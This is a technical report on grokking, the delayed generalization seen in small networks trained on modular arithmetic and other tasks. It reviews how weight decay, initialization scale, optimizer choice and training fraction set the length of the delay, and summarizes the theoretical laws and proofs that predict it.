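# How grokking depends on weight decay, initialization, optimizer and training fraction

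## Grokking and the settings that control it

Grokking is a rise in a neural network's test accuracy long after its training accuracy has become nearly perfect. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step until the outputs match a set of examples. Usually a network either improves on new examples as it improves on the training examples, or it overfits, meaning it fits the training examples but stays poor on everything else. A network that groks looks overfitted at first, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of steps, but eventually answers almost every new example correctly.

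Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*, using small networks that learned tables of arithmetic. The name comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something means to understand it completely. The literature search for *A Survey on Grokking* (2026) yielded 241 articles that cite the original paper and mention grokking in their title or abstract.

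Researchers can lengthen, shorten or remove the delay without changing the task, by changing how strongly training shrinks the weights, how large the weights are at the start, how many examples are used for training, or which rule updates the weights. These settings also interact. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), a mathematical analysis of a deliberately simple model, attributes whether and when grokking occurs to the combined effect of the starting weights, the strength of the signal in the data, how strongly training favours simpler solutions, and the number of examples relative to the dimension of the data.

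### The standard experiment

The usual task is to fill in the blanks of a table. In division modulo 97, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 96, and a ÷ b is the number c for which b × c leaves remainder a after division by 97. So 5 ÷ 3 is 34, because 3 × 34 = 102 = 97 + 5. Since b cannot be zero, the full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations. Power and colleagues trained the network on a random selection of these equations, the training set, and held back the rest as the test set, which they call the "validation set". The training fraction is the share of all possible equations that are in the training set.

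The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and no indication that 34 is next to 35, so it can learn about 34 only from the equations that contain it. Some tasks that look different to a person are therefore the same task for the network. Power and colleagues point out that multiplication of non-zero numbers modulo 97 is addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. Consistent with this, they found that subtraction and division need about the same amount of data.

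The table is a clean test because two very different sets of weights can fit the training equations perfectly. A memorizing solution fits only those equations, so its test accuracy should be about the same as guessing, or 1 in 97. A generalizing solution computes the rule behind the table and gets nearly everything right. Grokking is a wide horizontal gap between the training and test accuracy curves when both are plotted against the number of training steps.

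Power and colleagues used a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It had two layers, four attention heads and about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings (the learned vectors that represent the symbols). It took in the symbols "a", "÷", "b" and "=" and predicted c.

Their first published example was division modulo 97 with a training fraction of 50%. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and matched training accuracy only near step 1,000,000. A step is one update of the weights, computed from a small batch of equations. At the paper's usual batch size of 512, a million steps is roughly 110,000 passes through the 4,656 training equations.

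For most of their experiments, Power and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer with a weight decay of 1 and stopped after 100,000 steps. For the division run, which produced the curve that introduced grokking to the field, they allowed ten times as many steps and used Adam, a related optimizer, without weight decay. They explain in an appendix that they chose this set-up for the purpose of "emphasizing how late into the optimization process the generalization can begin". They also report that delayed generalization was typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize within the allotted steps, and that the training and validation curves tend to stay closer together with more data.

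### Loss, logits and the weight norm

The last layer of the network produces one number for every symbol that could be the answer. These numbers are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of symbol i. The network's answer is the symbol with the largest logit, and accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Training does not act on accuracy directly. It lowers the loss, which in these experiments is usually the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the examples, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer.

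Grokking depends on the fact that loss can change while accuracy stays the same. An answer counts as correct once its logit is the largest, by any amount. After that, the loss keeps falling as the logit margin (the distance between the correct answer's logit and the others) grows, and in exact arithmetic it never reaches zero. A network with perfect training accuracy can therefore still lower its training loss by changing its weights. In the division run, the test loss instead rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling, which means that the network was putting less and less probability on the correct answers during that time.

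The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the weights. The initialization scale α sets how large the weights are at the start of training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) multiplied all the standard random starting weights by α, so α = 1 is the standard initialization and α = 2 doubles the initial weight norm.

### Weight decay and the AdamW update

Weight decay is a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever the examples contain. A weight that does nothing to lower the loss drifts towards zero, and a weight that does useful work survives because the gradient keeps pushing it back up. (The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases.)

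Simple gradient descent subtracts the gradient, times a constant, from the weights. Adam first divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed AdamW, which adds the shrinking as a separate term:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · mₜ / (√vₜ + ε) − η λ θₜ

Here θₜ stands for the weights at step t, and the formula applies to each weight separately. The learning rate η sets the step size. The terms mₜ and vₜ are running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, both corrected for starting at zero. The constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, keeps the division from producing a huge step when vₜ is tiny. The strength of the weight decay is λ, and with λ = 0 the rule is Adam.

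Weight decay is a separate term in the update because an older way to shrink weights, L2 regularization, works differently under Adam. L2 regularization adds a penalty proportional to the squared weight norm to the loss. Under simple gradient descent, this is equivalent to weight decay once the strength is rescaled by the learning rate. But Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √vₜ along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no strength of L2 penalty reproduces true weight decay under adaptive optimizers like Adam. Two grokking experiments that both report "weight decay" with Adam may therefore have shrunk the weights differently, depending on which version the code used.

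With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1, which Power and colleagues used in most runs, each step removes a thousandth of every weight. Without gradient updates, the weights would fall to 37% of their size after 1,000 steps and to less than a ten-thousandth after 10,000. That is strong compared with the default of λ = 0.01 for *AdamW* in the PyTorch software library, or the 0.1 that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as a typical value for large language models. The equation above and PyTorch both multiply λ by the base learning rate, but Loshchilov and Hutter's own formula does not, so at this learning rate a λ of 1 here corresponds to a λ of 0.001 in theirs.

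### Measuring the delay

The grokking delay is the number of training steps between reaching a set accuracy on the training data, usually 99%, and reaching it on the test data. Manir and Rupa (2026) use this measure in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, and record a run as "did not grok" if its test accuracy never reaches 99% within the steps allowed. They reproduced grokking on addition modulo 97 with a training fraction of 20%, using a simpler network than a transformer and gradient descent with light weight decay. Training accuracy was perfect at step 1,000, and test accuracy passed 99% at step 33,000, a delay of 32,000 steps. Before the jump, test accuracy was about 20%. Guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%, so the network had apparently learned a little of the rule well before it grokked, although Manir and Rupa describe the 20% as near chance.

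The delay in that run is a small fraction of the delay in the original division run. But the two runs differ in task, network, optimizer, weight decay and training fraction, so comparing them doesn't show which of these shortened the delay. Finding out requires experiments that change one setting and hold the rest fixed.

Papers also differ somewhat in how they measure grokking. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, require 99% accuracy on the training data but only 98% on the test data, so that they don't count some runs that stayed just above 98% for a long time as grokking. They also measure the delay in epochs (full passes through the training set), while most other papers count steps. These differences matter little when the delay is 32,000 steps, but when it is only a few hundred, the choice of threshold can determine whether a run counts as grokking.

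### Four possible outcomes

The settings affect whether a network fits its training data, whether it generalizes, and how long generalization is delayed. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) sorted training runs into four classes, using explicit cut-offs based on when accuracy passes 90%.

| Outcome | Original name | Fits the training data within 100,000 steps | Fits the test data within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
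|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt generalization | Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization only | Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Failure to learn | Confusion | No | No | – |

Changing a single setting can move a network through several of these rows. Song and Ye trained transformers of many sizes on modular division, always using half of the possible equations. The smallest failed to fit even the training equations, somewhat larger ones generalized without delay, and even larger ones memorized first and grokked later.

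Whether the table classes a run as "grokking" or "memorization only" depends on when the experimenter stops training. By these cut-offs, the division run of Power and colleagues would count as "memorization only" at step 100,000, when its test accuracy had barely begun to rise, but the longer run showed that the network did generalize. Similarly, a report that a network "never" generalized usually means that it had not done so by the end of the training budget. For example, Power and colleagues' networks failed to learn the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 even when trained on 95% of the operation's table, and it is unknown whether more steps would have helped.

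Liu and colleagues then mapped the four outcomes over a grid of learning rates and weight decays. Grokking occupied a region between quick generalization and memorization, so they concluded that it looks like "an undesirable phase that stems from improperly tuned hyperparameters" (the settings chosen before training starts). On this view, a researcher can usually remove the delay by tuning the network better.

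That conclusion matters beyond modular arithmetic because writers on AI safety cite grokking as a small-scale case of sudden capability gain. For about the first 100,000 steps of the division run, a test would have found very little sign that the network could divide, but by step 1,000,000 it divided almost perfectly, with no change to its data or design. If large models can gain abilities in this way, a safety evaluation could miss an ability shortly before it appears. Some writers connect this with the "sharp left turn", a hypothesized point at which an AI system's capabilities suddenly extend to many new domains. But when engineers train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, they tune the settings for performance. The training data also differs from that of the standard experiment. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking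 in Language Models* that language models mostly train on text that repeats little, without an explicit division into training and test examples. If grokking appears only with very little training data, unusually large starting weights or no weight decay, it is weak evidence about how frontier models train. If it also appears under ordinary settings, and good tuning merely makes the delay too short to notice, the case for taking it seriously is much stronger.

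## Weight decay and the length of the delay

Over a wide range of settings, halving the weight decay λ roughly doubles the time a network needs to generalize. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues derived this inverse relationship from how training and test loss depend on the weight norm. In 2026, other researchers turned the argument into formulas that predict the delay of individual runs, and proved a version of it for a linear model.

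### An L-shaped and a U-shaped loss

The loss depends on too many weights to plot directly, so Liu and colleagues reduced it to a curve over a single number, the weight norm w. For each value of w, they looked for the weights of that norm with the lowest training loss. To do this, they trained the network as usual but rescaled the weights to norm w after every step. They then measured the training and test loss at the resulting weights.

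The training loss is L-shaped when plotted against the weight norm w. It is high at small norms because very small weights cannot fit the training examples. Beyond a certain norm it stays near zero, since any extra norm can go into weights that don't affect the output. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm, wc. Below wc the network fits neither the training nor the test examples, while above wc it can fit the training examples, but most solutions that do so memorize them. One proposed reason for this, circuit efficiency, is that a rule can produce large logits with smaller weights than memorized answers can.

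Grokking comes from the mismatch at weight norms above wc. A network that starts there quickly moves to nearby weights that fit the training examples. The training loss is flat at that point, so its gradient is close to zero and hardly moves the weights further. Something else has to bring the norm down to wc. Weight decay does this in most arithmetic experiments, but Liu and colleagues also allow for implicit regularization, a tendency of the training procedure itself to favour simpler solutions. One of their networks, which learned to predict a property of molecules, showed a delayed drop in test loss without weight decay (λ = 0). Some networks grok while their norm grows, which this account does not cover.

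### From shrinking weights to a number of steps

If weight decay is the only force left after memorization, the length of the delay follows from the AdamW update. With the gradient term at zero, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. Starting from the norm w₀ after memorization, the norm after t steps is

w(t) = w₀ (1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ w₀ exp(−ηλt)

The network generalizes when w(t) reaches wc. Solving for t gives the delay:

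t ≈ ln(w₀/wc) / (ηλ)

Suppose, for illustration, that η = 0.001 and that the norm after memorization is twice wc. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, the delay is about 690 steps at λ = 1 and about 69,000 steps at λ = 0.01. As λ approaches zero, the delay grows without limit.

The norm ratio affects the delay much less than λ does, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. Raising the ratio from 10 to 20 lengthens the delay by 30%, while halving λ doubles it.

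The formula leaves out any change in how the network represents its inputs. Liu and colleagues added this in a toy version of addition, where they tracked the "messiness" m of the vectors that stand for the numbers. At m = 0 the vectors lie in order along a line, which makes addition easy, and at m = 1 they are random. After memorization, ln w falls by ηλ per step while m barely changes. When the norm reaches the corner of the L, the training loss starts to rise and its gradient returns. The gradient resists further shrinking, and it also lowers m, because a tidier representation can fit the same examples with smaller weights. The network then drifts along the edge of the low-loss region until it reaches the generalizing solution. The total time is

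t = (L + h tan φ) / (ηλ)

where L is the distance to cover in ln w, h is the distance to cover in m, and φ is the angle between the edge and the direction in which the norm shrinks. With h = 0 this is the simple formula again. The delay is still inversely proportional to ηλ, but now the weights have to change direction as well as shrink.

### Tests of the inverse relationship

Liu and colleagues first tested the prediction by training a small network to imitate another of the same design. They doubled its standard starting weights and varied λ between 0.03 and 1. The number of steps the network took to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on λ, but the number it took to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to λ.

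The modular addition experiments used a one-layer transformer from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which attributes grokking to limited data combined with regularization. The modulus was 113, the training fraction 30% and the learning rate 0.001. The 1/λ relationship held over roughly two orders of magnitude. Some random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as its starting weights) consistently took longer than others, but each seed individually followed the relationship well.

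Liu and colleagues saw a delay on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, only after they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the starting weights by nine. Even then, the relationship held only for λ between about 0.1 and 1. The network generalized sooner than the formula predicts when λ was smaller, perhaps because implicit regularization was also shrinking its weights, and training began to fail when λ was larger.

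Training fails at high λ because the network needs weights of a certain size to fit its examples. If decay pushes the norm left of the corner of the L, the training loss rises, and in the extreme all the weights go to zero. AdamW also limits the size of individual weights. The gradient term moves a weight by at most about η per step, while decay removes ηλ times the weight's size. The two balance at a size of 1/λ, so no weight can settle above that. The limit is 1 at λ = 1 and 0.2 at λ = 5.

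### The norm-separation delay law

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, tried to turn the inverse relationship into a law with proven bounds. They work with the squared norm V = w² and compare its value at memorization, V_mem, with its value after grokking, V_post:

delay = Θ( (1/γ) · ln(V_mem / V_post) )

The symbol Θ means that the delay lies between two fixed multiples of the expression in brackets. The rate γ is ηλ for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which lacks Adam's rescaling, and at least ηλ for AdamW. The law also implies that there is no delay unless V_mem exceeds V_post. On sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on a few of many input bits, the norm was larger at the end of training than at memorization in all 15 runs, and none showed a delay.

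The proof is for SGD, but in the paper's experiments SGD never memorized the training examples. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay shrank the network's weights to almost nothing before the network had fitted them. All the experimental evidence on the length of the delay therefore comes from AdamW.

For their main test of weight decay, Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on half of the equations for addition modulo 97, with ten seeds for each λ. The approximate delays in the table come from their reported averages, and the last column applies the simple formula to their norms. In terms of V, the formula is ln(V_mem/V_post)/(2ηλ), because the logarithm of a squared ratio is twice the logarithm of the ratio.

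| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean step at 99% test accuracy | Approximate delay | Delay from the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 4,200 | 3,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | – | – |
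| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |

Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the simple formula comes within about 20% of the delay without any fitted constant, even though the argument behind it ignores the gradient. However, the delay shrinks about twelvefold over this range, while the formula predicts an eight- to ninefold drop.

Truong and colleagues instead compare the total number of steps, which falls only sixfold rather than tenfold. The total includes the time to memorize, which grew from roughly 600 steps to 1,100 as decay became stronger. This explains the smaller drop better than their suggestion that a norm ratio shrinks as λ rises, since the logarithm of that ratio increases from 1.94 to 2.28.

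The failures at the two ends of the table have different causes. At λ = 2 the network memorized at a squared norm of about 600, compared with about 2,600 at λ = 1, so strong decay had already removed the gap that the law requires. Truong and colleagues also attribute the failure at λ = 0.01 to a missing gap, but their V_post for those runs is the norm of a network that had not grokked when training stopped. The squared norm had fallen by about a fifth and was presumably still falling. These runs probably ended too early, since they lasted 15,000 steps and the simple formula, with a log ratio of 2, gives a delay of about 100,000.

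To test the other half of the law, how the delay depends on the norm ratio, they held λ and η fixed and changed the modulus. Over 49 runs, the correlation between predicted and measured delay was 0.91.

They also propose a way to forecast the delay during training. When training accuracy reaches 99%, the experimenter records V_mem, tracks the norm for another 100 steps, and fits an exponential curve that levels off at a floor. The fit gives γ and an estimate of V_post. Over 60 seeds, the forecast was off by 34.6% on average and was too long in 57 of them. All 60 runs used the same settings, and the delay varied by only about 19% from seed to seed, so the average delay from a few earlier runs would have been a better forecast.

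### The first-passage law

A harder test is to fit the constants at one setting and predict the delay at others. Largely the same team did this in a second preprint: Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, propose the formula

delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V⋆) / (2κηλ)

The name comes from the idea that a network groks when its squared norm first falls below a threshold, V⋆. The factor κ corrects for AdamW's gradient term, which doesn't vanish after memorization and slows the norm's decline. Both constants were measured on ten runs with η = 0.001, λ = 1 and modulus 97. The median κ was 0.252, and V⋆ was 2,501, the median squared norm when test accuracy first reached 50%.

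They then predicted the delay of 46 other runs from the value of V_mem in each:

| Test runs | Number of runs | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, modulus 97, other values of η and λ | 26 | 17.7% |
| The same, plus networks without attention | 34 | 18.0% |
| The same, plus other moduli | 46 | 23.3% |

The first row is the strongest result, because its error of 17.7% is about as large as the variation between seeds at a single setting, even though the longest delay among its 26 runs was 41 times the shortest. Most of this accuracy seems to come from the factor 1/(ηλ). Across the nine settings in that row, the median number of steps to grok multiplied by ηλ stays between 2.8 and 4.9, while λ varies about twentyfold. When Truong and colleagues regressed the delay on the log norm ratio alone, it explained only 8% of the variation.

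The second row is weaker evidence than it appears, because four of the ten calibration runs already used a network without attention. The average in the third row obscures an error of about 70% at modulus 53, the smallest tested. The threshold V⋆ changed with the modulus, so a value measured on one task does not reliably apply to another. All 46 test runs grokked, so the law predicts how long grokking takes but not whether it happens.

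### What happens when the norm stops shrinking

Truong and colleagues also intervened at the moment of memorization, with three runs for each intervention. Three control runs grokked after 2,000 to 4,000 steps. When they rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm constant, no run grokked within 30,000 steps. When they set λ to zero instead, the norm grew and again no run grokked. In this network, then, weight decay causes generalization within 30,000 steps, but only if it can shrink the norm.

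This doesn't show that a network without decay never groks. The original division run did, but only after far more than 30,000 steps.

A third intervention fits the formula less well. Truong and colleagues multiplied all the weights by 0.9 once, at memorization, which lowers V by 19%. With their constants, the formula predicts that this shortens the delay by about 420 steps. Instead, the median change was an increase of 80 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 353 steps shorter to 419 steps longer. Three runs are too few to rule out a small effect, but the predicted reduction lies just outside the interval.

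Their explanation is that the weight vector also has to turn. Shrinking every weight by the same factor shortens the vector without changing its direction, and in these networks it leaves nearly all of the network's answers the same. In the runs that grokked, the vector had turned about 47 degrees from its direction at memorization by the time the network generalized. In the runs with a frozen norm or no decay, it stopped at about 12 degrees.

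This fits the longer formula in *Omnigrok*, in which shrinking the weights restores the gradient, which then reorganizes the representation. Liu and colleagues also trained a transformer on modular addition with the norm held at 0.8 times its standard starting value, and this almost eliminated the delay. So a network can generalize at a constant norm, unless the norm is high enough for the training loss to stay flat.

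### Where the two laws disagree

The two preprints seem to contradict each other about AdamW largely because they use different baselines for how fast weight decay alone shrinks the squared norm, V. In the norm-separation paper, V shrinks 1.41 times as fast as a baseline of ηλ, and in the first-passage paper it shrinks about four times more slowly than a baseline of 2ηλ. The correct baseline is 2ηλ, because a step that multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ multiplies V by (1 − ηλ)², or about 1 − 2ηλ. Measured against 2ηλ, the figure of 1.41 becomes about 0.7, so in both papers AdamW shrinks the norm more slowly than weight decay alone would.

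Most of the remaining gap comes from the curves Truong and colleagues fitted. The norm-separation paper uses a curve in which V can level off above zero. The main fit in the first-passage paper has no such floor, which lowers the estimated rate. When they added a floor to that fit, the rate was 0.31 to 0.86 times the baseline, depending on the network and settings.

The two formulas also differ on when generalization occurs. In the norm-separation law, the delay ends when the norm reaches its final value. In the first-passage runs, test accuracy typically reached 50% when V had fallen to about 20% of V_mem, and V eventually fell to about 4% of V_mem. A slower rate with a higher threshold can give a similar delay, which helps explain why both formulas fit their own data reasonably well.

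A value of λ that is too strong in one set-up can evidently work well in another. At λ = 2 with modulus 97, only three of ten runs grokked in the norm-separation paper, and they needed more than 40,000 steps on average. In the first-passage paper, the three transformer test runs with the same λ, learning rate and modulus grokked after a median of 1,400 steps. The norm-separation runs trained on 50% of the equations in batches of 512, while the first-passage runs trained on 40% in full batches. Nobody has isolated which difference matters.

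### A proof for ridge regression

Both laws rely on measurements to connect a smaller norm with better test accuracy. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved the whole sequence of early overfitting, a long period of poor generalization and eventual success, for a much simpler model. Its output is the inner product of a weight vector θ with a fixed list of features φ(x), so training changes the weights but never the features. The target is a function of the same kind with unknown weights θ\*. Training uses ridge regression (squared error with L2 regularization) and simple gradient descent, so the penalty acts as weight decay:

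θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) θₜ − (η/n) Σᵢ ⟨θₜ − θ\*, φ(xᵢ)⟩ φ(xᵢ)

where n is the number of training examples and the angle brackets denote the inner product.

The sum in the update rule only adds multiples of the training examples' feature vectors. If there are more features than examples, some directions are perpendicular to all of these vectors. In those directions, only weight decay changes θ, multiplying its random initial components by 1 − ηλ at each step. These components don't affect the training error, but they do affect the test error, because the feature vectors of new examples point partly in those directions. The model can therefore fit its training data quickly and still do poorly on new examples until weight decay has shrunk these components. This is the same exponential shrinking as in *Omnigrok*, except that here the gradient in those directions is exactly zero.

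In the theorem, t₁ is the last step at which the training error is above a small number ε, and t₂ is the first step at which the test error is below a chosen level c. Xu and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, enough features and mild conditions on the features, a small enough weight decay λ makes the delay t₂ − t₁ arbitrarily long with high probability. The test error still ends up below ε. They also showed that tuning can remove the delay, and concluded that avoiding grokking requires no new architecture or training algorithm. In their experiments with non-linear networks, the delay depended on the settings in qualitatively the same way.

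Since the features are fixed, the theorem shows that a network can grok without learning a new representation, though not that transformers grok this way. With λ = 0, the random part of θ would never shrink in the linear model, so the model cannot explain how the original division run generalized without weight decay. The random part comes entirely from the starting weights, so making them smaller should also shorten the delay, because decay has less to remove.

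## Initialization scale

The initialization scale α can determine whether generalization is delayed at all. The delay formula, ln(w₀/wc)/(ηλ), gives no delay if the starting norm w₀ is at or below wc, which according to Liu and colleagues is usually the case with standard initialization. When they trained a student network to imitate another network, the student with α = 0.5 generalized quickly at every weight decay they tried, including zero. With α = 2 and no weight decay, it had still not generalized when training ended at step 100,000.

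Large starting weights also let a network fit its training examples while its internal features barely change. According to one influential theory, grokking occurs when those features later change.

### Creating grokking on images, reviews and molecules

Liu and colleagues enlarged the starting weights to produce grokking on three tasks where it is normally absent. They also had to shrink the training sets, because with plenty of data the training and test losses depend on the weight norm in much the same way. A network is then unlikely to fit its training examples without also fitting the test examples.

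The MNIST experiments used a three-layer network trained with AdamW to minimize the squared error. With 1,000 training images and enlarged starting weights (α = 9 in the weight decay tests), the network fitted the training images quickly, but its test accuracy rose much later, as in the original arithmetic experiments. At the standard scale, training and test errors were both low, so generalization was not delayed.

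The second task was to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. With 1,000 reviews and α = 6, the network fitted the training reviews within about 100 steps, but its test accuracy began to improve only around step 1,000, and more gradually than in modular arithmetic. At α = 1, it generalized early and improved little afterwards. However, the two runs also differed in weight decay, which was 1 at α = 6 and 0 at α = 1. Strong weight decay normally shortens the delay, so it is unlikely to have caused this one, but the experiment does not rule that out.

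The third experiment is a cleaner test of α. A network learned to predict the polarizability of small molecules (how easily an electric field distorts their electron clouds) from 200 training molecules in the QM9 database. Neither run used weight decay. With α = 3, the test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000, long after the network had fitted its training data. There was no delayed drop with α = 1.

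### Removing it from modular addition

Liu and colleagues also nearly eliminated grokking in modular addition by holding a transformer's weight norm at 0.8 times its standard starting value. In a normal run, the weight norm rises, peaks while the network fits only the training equations, and then falls below its starting value as the network generalizes. Holding the norm fixed prevented the rise, and training and test accuracy improved almost together.

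This intervention both lowers the starting norm and stops it from growing, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Truong and colleagues showed with their frozen-norm runs that a constant norm is not enough by itself.

### Why modular arithmetic groks at the standard scale

Modular arithmetic groks without unusually large starting weights (α = 1), but MNIST does not. Liu and colleagues argue that this is because the tasks differ in how much they depend on learning a good representation of the inputs.

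In their toy version of addition, the network adds the vectors of two numbers and works out the answer from the total. If the vectors lie in order along a line, all pairs with the same sum give the same total, so for p numbers the rest of the network must distinguish only about p cases. If the vectors are random, different pairs give different totals, and the number of cases grows like p². Fitting more cases takes larger weights, so wc is higher for a random representation than for an orderly one. The network starts with random vectors, and a starting norm that suits them is too large for the orderly representation it eventually learns. A modular arithmetic run at α = 1 therefore behaves like a run with enlarged weights.

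MNIST differs from modular arithmetic because its raw pixels are already a good representation. Liu and colleagues estimate that a better representation raises test accuracy from about 95% to 100% on MNIST, but from chance to 100% on modular arithmetic.

To test this, they blended each image with an artificial one in which every pixel equals the label, so that an image of a 2 gradually turned into a grid of 2s. This hardly changed the training or test loss. In the toy addition task, a similar blend between random and orderly vectors changed the test loss a lot but the training loss only slightly. The results fit the explanation, but the MNIST test used all 60,000 training images, so the large amount of data may account for part of the difference.

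### How large weights keep the features fixed

In a network with L layers of weights, no bias terms and ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output by αᴸ. With three layers and α = 9, the output is 729 times larger. A tiny relative change in the weights then changes the output a great deal, so the network can reach its targets before its weights have moved far relative to their size. Its hidden features therefore stay close to their random starting values.

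Researchers call this lazy training. As long as the weights stay close to their starting values θ₀, a linear approximation describes the network well:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Under this approximation, the network behaves like a linear model, much like the ridge regression model of Xu and colleagues. Its fixed features are the entries of ∇f(θ₀, x), called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) features. In rich training, the weights move far enough for the approximation to fail, and the features adapt to the task.

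The scaling property also creates a problem for the idea that a network generalizes because its norm has reached the right range. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, point out that rescaling all the weights of such a network multiplies every logit by the same positive factor, so the largest logit stays the largest. The network can therefore give the same sets of answers at every norm. A large norm cannot prevent generalization by limiting what the network can compute, so the explanation has to come from which solutions training finds.

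### A proof of the late switch

Lyu and colleagues proved that large starting weights and light weight decay lead to a long lazy phase followed by a sharp switch. For classification into two classes, labelled yᵢ = +1 or −1, they assume the following:

- Multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by cᴸ, and the output is a smooth function of the weights.
- Training starts from αθ̄, where θ̄ is a fixed vector, and the output is zero for every input at the start.
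- A linear classifier that uses the NTK features at θ̄ can separate the training examples.
- Weight decay is positive but shrinks as a power of α: λ = Θ(α⁻ᵖ) for some constant p > 0.
- Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on an exponential loss that behaves like cross-entropy once the examples are well classified.

The conclusion concerns two moments, one just before and one just after (ln α)/λ. For any constant c between 0 and 1, they are

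t⁻ = (1 − c) (ln α)/λ and t⁺ = (1 + c) (ln α)/λ

As α goes to infinity, the network at t⁻ gives the same answers as the linear classifier that separates the training examples by the widest margin in the fixed NTK features. At some time between (ln α)/λ and t⁺, the direction of its weights comes close to a candidate solution of a different problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

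Training now favors the smallest weights that classify every training example with a margin of at least 1, and the network can change its features to reach them. A "candidate" satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but is not guaranteed to be the best solution. Lyu and colleagues proved a similar result for regression with squared error.

The proof rests on the observation that weight decay shrinks the weights while hardly turning them:

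θ(t) ≈ α e^(−λt) θ̄

While the factor α e^(−λt) is large, the network can fit the data by turning its weight vector only slightly. The factor falls to 1 at t = (ln α)/λ. After that, the network can keep fitting the data only by turning its weights substantially, which changes its features. Since t is the number of steps times the learning rate η, the switch comes after about (ln α)/(ηλ) steps, which is the delay formula with α in place of the norm ratio. The proof also explains why grokking is sudden. Because c can be arbitrarily small, the switch takes only a small fraction of the total time when α is large enough.

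In a simple example, Lyu and colleagues trained a model to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries, with α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. In the lazy phase, the theory predicts that the model reproduces the known entries (and their mirror images) and puts zeros everywhere else. In the rich phase, training favors tables with a simple structure, and a multiplication table's structure is very simple because every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. The model fitted its training entries in about 10 steps, and the test loss dropped after about a million. The formula gives 230,000 steps, roughly a quarter of that, which is reasonable for a result that is exact only in the limit of infinite α.

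The theorem does not guarantee that the second solution is better than the first. Lyu and colleagues also constructed a task that suits the lazy solution but not the rich one, and observed what they call "misgrokking". The network reached 100% test accuracy early on, but after much more training its accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level for two classes.

The theorem covers neither the standard transformer, because attention does not scale with the weights in the required way, nor ReLU networks, which are not smooth. But a two-layer ReLU network behaved as the theory suggests when it learned addition modulo 97 with a training fraction of 40%, using gradient descent on the whole training set, η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy stayed near chance until about ten million. Raising α from 1 to 100 delayed the rise in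 test accuracy further. In the runs that varied α, Lyu and colleagues initialized the second layer to zero, because the enlarged weights would otherwise produce huge random outputs and make training unstable.

### Grokking while the weight norm grows

If the important change is from lazy to rich training, it should be possible to control grokking without changing the weight norm. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, did this by multiplying the network's output by a constant s. (They call it α, which in this report means the initialization scale.) To keep the runs comparable, they subtracted the network's initial output and divided the learning rate by s². Raising s makes training lazier for the same reason that raising α does. In a two-layer network, doubling the starting weights has about the same effect as quadrupling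 s.

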